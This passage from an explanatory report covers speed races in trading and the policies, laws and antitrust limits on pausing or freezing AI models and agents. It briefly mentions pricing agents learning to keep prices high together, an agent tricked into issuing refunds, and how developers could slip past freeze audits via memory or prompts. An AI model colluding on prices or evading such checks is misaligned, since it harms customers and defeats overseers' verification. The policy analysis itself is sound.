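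They also measured one such race, in which traders exploited price gaps between a New York fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and a Chicago futures contract on the same index. When the price of one moved, the other lagged briefly, and a fast firm could profit from the gap. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed. Traders had become more than ten times faster, and the fastest could still make about $75 million a year in total from these gaps.

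### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders. It then matches them all at a single price. An order that arrives early in the interval has no priority over one that arrives late.

In the example, the market maker now usually has time to cancel its offer before the auction. If the snipers are a tenth of a millisecond faster, their advantage matters only when the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, the auction goes to the highest bidder, so the nine snipers bid the price up towards $100.20 and the market maker sells at close to the new value. In a continuous market, the fastest sniper would have bought at $100.05.

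Unlike a freeze, this market design lets each firm decide how fast to be and how much to spend on speed, but a small lead earns almost nothing. The exchange therefore doesn't have to inspect anyone's computers.

The size of the wider race was hard to measure for years, because standard market data include only the orders that succeed. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015. These records included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

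In the shares of each of the 100 largest British companies, there was a race about once a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

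The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange's data over one autumn, so it is much less certain than the London results. An individual investor loses roughly 0.005% of the amount traded, or 50 pence on £10,000. Few investors would notice that, let alone move their business to avoid it, which helps to explain why the race has continued.

### Speed bumps and Taiwan's auctions

Some exchanges have tried a simpler remedy, a short delay known as a speed bump. The American exchange IEX delays traders' messages by 350 millionths of a second. Delaying every message equally doesn't end the race, because the first message sent is still the first to arrive. IEX's delay helps because the exchange uses that time to update the prices of certain orders before the snipers' messages arrive.

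An exchange can also delay only the traders who want to accept an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel the offer. TSX Alpha in Canada introduced such a delay, of one to three milliseconds, in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) concluded that market makers on Alpha used the delay to avoid unprofitable trades, and that trading became more expensive on other exchanges as a result. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that the delay had affected trading costs across the whole market.

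The two studies disagree about the damage, but the mechanism that worries Chen and colleagues is plausible. A large order often reaches several exchanges at almost the same time. A market maker on the delayed exchange can see trades happening elsewhere and withdraw its offer before the rest of the order arrives. The delay then protects the market maker from ordinary investors as well as from snipers. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the speed bump, so neither study fully isolates the speed bump's effect.

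Taiwan's stock exchange went in the opposite direction, switching from regular auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. In its later years, the auction system had matched orders every five seconds. If Budish and colleagues are right, sniping should have increased after the switch and market makers should have charged investors more. But share prices around the world were swinging violently at the start of the pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison of trading costs would mix the effects of the pandemic with those of the switch. Taiwan's experience does show that a major exchange can run on auctions for years, although its five-second interval was about 50 times as long as the one in the example.

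### Would exchanges adopt the remedy on their own?

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why American exchanges have little reason to offer batch auctions, even though investors would pay less under them and an exchange that offered them should therefore attract business.

The same share trades on many exchanges, and traders send each order to whichever exchange offers the best price, so competition keeps trading fees close to zero. Exchanges instead make money by selling speed, charging trading firms for fast data feeds and for space to put their computers next to the exchange's own. Batch auctions would make both much less valuable.

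If only one exchange adopted auctions, it could win trades from its rivals and charge a higher fee, because investors would save more than the fee cost them. But its rivals could copy the design, and competition would then push fees back towards zero, while the exchanges would no longer earn money from selling speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exchange earns 10 a year from selling speed. It could earn 15 a year as the only exchange with auctions, but only 1 a year after its rivals copied it. If they took a year to do that, it would earn 19 over five years by adopting auctions, compared with 50 by doing nothing.

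Budish and colleagues describe the exchanges' choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Together the exchanges prefer the speed race to continue, but each is tempted to end it. This reverses most of the earlier dilemmas, in which firms wanted to slow down together but each had a reason to speed up. The exchanges need no agreement to resist the temptation if they expect rivals to copy such a move quickly. A new exchange has no speed revenue to lose, but imitation might also eliminate its profits before it had recovered the cost of setting up.

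They therefore propose a modest remedy, in which a regulator would reduce the cost of introducing a new design or protect the first exchange to adopt it from imitation for a time. This might be enough, but waiting for the market to act probably would not be. An online marketplace that earns money from fast pricing tools or priority data access could face a similar conflict, in addition to the reasons Brown and MacKay identify for preferring unequal speeds.

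### When a common limit works and when it backfires

A limit that applies to every firm can protect each one from faster rivals and still leave customers worse off. German stations lost nothing to faster competitors by obeying the noon rule, and their petrol margins apparently rose. The details of a limit therefore matter as much as getting every firm to accept it.

One such detail is whether the rule limits changes in both directions. The German rule restricts only increases, so stations have a reason to raise prices further than they need to while they can. Rules on agents could create a similar incentive. If developers could add abilities to an agent only on fixed dates but remove them at any time, they might release features that were not ready rather than wait for the next date. A regulator would still want developers to withdraw a dangerous feature at once, so it would have to control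 what goes into each release as well as when it happens.

The limits also differ in how much they reveal to rivals. Batch auctions hide orders until the exchange matches them, and a Perth station commits to its price before it sees its rivals' prices for that day. Germany's rule instead gives all sellers a shared time to raise prices, in full view of one another. A common update schedule for pricing agents could have either effect. It would give each agent a stable environment to learn in, as in Arslan and Yüksel's method, but that stability can also make it easier for agents to learn to keep prices high. Perth's experience suggests that hiding prices for a day is not enough to prevent this if sellers can study the full history afterwards. On some platforms, regularly changing which agents are paired together might work better.

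Firms also look for ways around a limit. German stations changed prices less often but by larger amounts, and raised them early when they could foresee a higher tax. In finance, a speed bump on one exchange may push costs onto other exchanges. An agent's developer would have even more ways around a limit. If a rule fixed only the weights, the developer could put what the agent had learned into its memory, prompt or tools, and if a rule limited only the number of updates, the developer could make each one bigger. Batch auctions avoid much of this because they reduce what a firm can earn from being slightly faster, however it gets that speed. Nothing equivalent exists yet for coding assistants, whose customers benefit directly when one developer improves its product before another.

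## Company policies and laws on when AI systems may be updated

The developers of the largest AI models mostly decide their own timing, under policies that they write and can change, whereas petrol stations and stock exchanges follow timing rules that a government or an exchange enforces. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies on when to hold back a new model, and under these policies each company's conduct depends partly on what its rivals do.

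### When Anthropic and OpenAI would hold back a model

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, matched each level of model capability with a set of safeguards. As the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied whether or not rivals also paused.

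On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to follow its industry-wide recommendations even if other developers don't. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates those recommendations from what the company plans to do regardless of others. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

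An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises, which depends on its competitors. The first two promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
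| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the situation that close competition makes most likely, in which several firms are level and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, still included the appendix. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

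OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

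Both companies have nevertheless slowed down unilaterally. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The security work caused "great cost and delays", and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to employee use, and then to public release. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter requirements slow its releases, and it had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

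Anthropic then postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continue during the delay and make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

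It is hard to tell how much these delays cost. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's own pause as a real competitive cost but gives no figure. Investors did not seem to expect much harm from Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that same day. The post also notes that Anthropic's current products kept shipping on schedule, so the delay had not yet left the company with less to sell.

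### Promises about new models do not cover agents in use

All of these commitments concern training or releasing a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI also test and report on models already in use, but neither policy limits how often the company may update them.

Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, its policy requires it to discuss how that changes the analysis. An earlier version, from October 2024, came closer to regulating updates. It called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. Anthropic could keep improving the model in the meantime.

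OpenAI assumes frequent model updates. In its 2025 framework, the company says developers can now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, so testing has to become fast enough to keep up.

Neither policy limits how fast an agent adapts through its memory. Anthropic's Claude snapshots, described in the first section, have fixed weights, but a deployer can build an agent on one and let the agent's notes change every minute. The kind of freeze that would stop agents from adapting to one another appears only in laws written for other industries.

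### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that diagnoses or treats patients before a manufacturer may sell it. For years it authorised almost only "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. A manufacturer can alter a locked algorithm, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new review first.

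That arrangement discourages improvement, since every substantial retraining means another application. In December 2022, Congress therefore wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
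2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests a new version must pass and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in lung scans, and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test set. The company wouldn't need another review to release a version that finds 96%, but it would need one for a version that finds 93%, or for one that also looks for heart disease, which the plan doesn't cover.

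The FDA accepted an early plan of this kind in 2020, for software that guides nurses and other users through heart ultrasound scans. Most existing products still have no such plan. By the end of 2024 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them before the law on change plans passed.

A manufacturer worried about rivals would find such a plan far easier to accept than a freeze, because every competitor needs the same approval and a firm that can specify its improvements in advance can make them quickly. The plan is in effect a legally enforced limit on drift, like the one Barez proposes for AI models. But the FDA reviews one device at a time, so it would not detect two products adapting to each other while each stayed within its own plan.

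### The EU AI Act: planned learning and unplanned change

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

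Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A hiring tool could adjust its rankings every week within limits set at the start, while an unplanned change that affected its accuracy could require a new assessment. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes responsible for the system as if it had built it.

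Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become the data from which it later learns. For example, a hiring tool that mostly recommends graduates of one university will mostly receive performance data on those graduates. This rule covers a system's effect on its own future data, and it would not obviously apply to two firms' agents that learn from each other.

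Most of the agents in earlier sections fall outside these rules because ordinary retail pricing and coding assistance are not on the high-risk list. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Retraining a deployed agent on a few days of customer feedback would use a tiny fraction of that. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

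### Trading algorithms: testing again before each substantial update

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, part of the EU's rules on financial markets, requires European investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their software before its first use and before every substantial update. The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm then deploys the algorithm within preset limits, for example on the value of its orders and the number of markets it trades on.

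The firm also has to record who made each material change, when, and who approved it. It reviews its whole system at least once a year, and it must always be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once as an emergency stop.

In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Freezing the software would have prevented this accident, but so would a proper check before release.

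The regulation suits programs that engineers change in distinct steps. An agent that learns from every trade might behave quite differently after a month without any single update being substantial. Firms must decide for themselves when a series of small changes adds up to a large one. The tests are also limited because a firm can simulate a stressed market but doesn't have its rivals' learning agents to test against.

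### RealPage: learning only from old data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords gave the software private data about their leases and received recommendations based partly on their competitors' data. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the department announced the terms in November 2025.

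RealPage's software may no longer use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, and RealPage must accept a court-appointed monitor.

This rule comes closer than any other in this section to slowing co-adaptation directly. RealPage can retrain its models as often as it likes, but the private data it uses from other landlords must be a year old. If a landlord raises its rents today, RealPage can't train on the private record of that decision until next year, when the landlord may have changed its rents again. A developer acting alone would also find this rule easier to follow than a freeze, since it could keep fixing and improving the rest of its product.

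The settlement binds only RealPage, and its delay does not cover public information, so agents that watch advertised rents could still respond to one another within minutes. Old data also does not stop firms from learning to coordinate, as petrol retailers in Perth did over several years.

### Bills before the US Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

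Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

Amodei also calls for legislation of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His five principles include tests, outside evaluators in each company, and "speed limits" on using AI to build its own successors. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in this way. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

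These measures would ease some of the competitive pressure on a cautious developer, because its American rivals would face the same delays. But they are aimed at dangerous capabilities, and a pricing agent needs no new capability to learn that rivals match its price cuts. A limit on capability growth could therefore do nothing to prevent co-adaptation. Whether an approval rule covered updates to deployed agents would depend on how the regulator defined a new model.

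### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Rival developers could agree among themselves to freeze their agents instead of waiting for a law. In the United States, they would risk breaking the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. But courts treat some kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any justification.

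*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses the legal risk of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, independent evaluators test each new model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has found a remedy. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, and serious if they sign a contract with one another.

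To make a joint pause reliable, developers would need to notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors, and a prosecutor could use all of this as evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

Other lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former officials who think existing law allows companies to cooperate on safety. But it notes that the clearest official guidance, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, covers sharing technical information about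 threats. That statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions beyond what the law required. The companies had earlier worked together on technology to reduce emissions, and the Commission did not penalize that research. The legal line may therefore fall between joint research and agreements not to compete on quality.

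A joint freeze on deployed agents is narrower than the pauses these lawyers discuss, because each developer could go on building new models. But the developers would still be agreeing not to improve a product that customers are using, which looks uncomfortably like the carmakers' promise. The legal objection is stronger for pricing agents, because a joint freeze can keep prices high, as in the second section's example, and a court that struck down such an agreement would be protecting the public.

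The wording of an agreement matters too. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second description would let developers share what they know about how agents adapt to one another, but it would hardly let them agree on a freeze.

### Checking that a frozen agent has not changed

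Any agreement to freeze needs a way to detect violations. Weights are the easiest part to check. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any number in the file changes. A developer could publish the hash of its weights when the freeze starts, and an auditor could recalculate it at any time to check for changes.

This proves that a file is unchanged, but not that customers are using that file. An auditor might also send the live service a set of test questions and compare its answers with those of a stored copy. The answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to compare many of them. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used such a statistical test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. An auditor who found a difference would still have to investigate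 its cause, which can be innocent, since providers often compress a model to run it more cheaply.

Some processors can sign a statement of exactly which software and weights they have loaded. An auditor can use these statements to confirm that a service is running the approved model file, provided the auditor trusts the chip's maker and checks every machine. A partial check could miss a machine that differs from the rest, like Knight Capital's eighth server, which was left running old code.

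An agent's memory and prompts are harder to check than its weights. An agent may keep separate notes for each of millions of customers, and the notes may contain private information that no auditor should read. A hash could show that nobody had altered the notes, but only if the freeze banned new ones. Prompts often include the date, the customer's question and documents the agent has just looked up, so an auditor would have to check the fixed instructions separately from the parts that are meant to change. Outside tools can change without the developer's knowledge. A contract that froze only weights would be fairly simple to check, but nearly useless against agents that adapt through their notes.

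Outsiders have even less evidence for checking promises about pace than promises about particular files. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date of the training run the company postponed. OpenAI has proposed limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. The measure also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

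Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more. With an employee's access, they could read the deployment logs and ask engineers what they had recently changed, though they might still miss a change that the company wanted to hide. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom American regulators station in large banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff.

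### Urgent fixes and firms outside the rule

A complete freeze would also stop a developer from fixing a dangerous fault. The Go programs described in the fourth section kept losing to a known attack until their developer retrained them. A frozen customer-service agent would stay just as vulnerable if someone found a way to make it issue refunds to strangers.

The FDA generally requires no new review for a change whose only effect is to strengthen a medical device's cybersecurity, though the manufacturer must document the change. A freeze on agents could have a similar exception. Many emergencies would not require changing the weights, because the developer could instead block a tool, tighten the agent's permissions or add a filter in front of it, and tell the auditor within a day.

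But an exception for safety invites abuse. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety from its 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as such research. A coding agent that gets better at finding security flaws in its own code probably gets better at programming generally. Allowing only emergency changes that restrict what the agent can do would reduce disputes over what qualifies, but it would also rule out some real repairs.

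Companies that never joined are a larger problem. When OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that companies and governments in several countries would have to accept the same limits, though no treaty obliges them to. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's proposal requires both American and Chinese laboratories to take part. Amodei estimates that Chinese laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

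A six-month American freeze that also halted development might then use up most or all of the lead at the lower end of that range. If the freeze covered only agents in use, developers could continue their research and release the results at the end, so they would lose customers for a while but keep most of their technical advantage. Also, nobody can freeze a copy of a freely downloadable model that a user runs and retrains at home.

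Companies that a rule doesn't cover matter more in some markets than in others. A rule for every seller on one online marketplace leaves few competitors outside it, but customers of coding assistants can switch to a foreign supplier in an afternoon.

### Freezing on condition that others do

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Making a pause conditional in this way avoids much of the danger of freezing alone. In the pricing example, if each firm promises to freeze only while the other does, and each can check, neither firm can exploit the other's freeze. Either both freeze and earn 7.01, or both adapt and earn 2.52, so a firm loses nothing by making the offer.

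The offer can still be worth accepting when checks are imperfect. If the rival secretly keeps adapting, the honest firm earns 2.18, only a little less than without any agreement, so it does better to join if it thinks the rival is at least 7% likely to comply. If undercutting is more profitable, with *T* at 12, that threshold rises to about 23%.

Cheating is the greater worry, because each firm could raise its profit by 0.49 if it secretly adapted while its rival stayed frozen, or by 2.72 with *T* at 12. If an auditor catches half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.98, or 5.44 with *T* at 12, to make cheating unprofitable. A public promise with no penalty attached works only if the damage to the firm's reputation is at least that large.

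The condition can also be so demanding that it never applies. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's offer as one that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. If each of four rivals has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is about 66%. With nine rivals, it falls to 39%. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the situations in its appendix apply.

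Better drafting could answer part of this objection. A developer could name the rivals that matter, say how much of the market must join, let an outside auditor decide whether the condition holds, and set an expiry date for the offer. Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. An offer with those details would be much harder to evade, and it would give each rival a clear choice to accept or refuse in public.

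A conditional freeze, in which a company offers to stop updating its AI agents if competitors do the same, would look more like a contract than an unconditional freeze would. American regulators have acted against companies that merely invited rivals to collude, even in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, which had told investors on a conference call how it would price if its only competitor cooperated. A conditional freeze has a very different purpose, but a company's lawyers would notice that it resembles this kind of invitation.

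OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards reserves the right to do less if other developers do less, whereas Anthropic offered to do more if others did. If every developer adopted a clause like OpenAI's, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, though the clause's promise to remain more protective would slow the decline.

### Agreements with a government's approval

Companies worried about antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they intend to do, and the department tells them whether it currently plans to challenge it. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance or letters of this kind to a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

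A letter is quicker than legislation, and officials can withdraw it if the agreement turns out badly. But its protection is incomplete, because federal decisions about whom to prosecute do not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei has described his request as a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies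 writing the rules under the protection of a waiver.

Their suspicion is reasonable in the case of a freeze, because the market leader keeps its lead until the freeze ends, while a newcomer with a weaker agent is forbidden to catch up. An approved agreement could reduce this problem by exempting small firms, but then the leaders' agents would be frozen while some rivals' agents adapted, which is what the leaders wanted to avoid.

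Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind firms that refused to join an agreement, and an elected legislature would decide how much competition to give up. He doesn't expect Congress to act soon. For agents already in use, lawmakers could start without a freeze. They could follow the FDA's method and require each developer to file its planned changes, with tests that every new version must pass, or they could set a minimum age for data about rivals, as in RealPage.

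Governments can also act informally and much faster. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Such a request needs no agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem. But it slows only one company and leaves its rivals free to keep releasing models.
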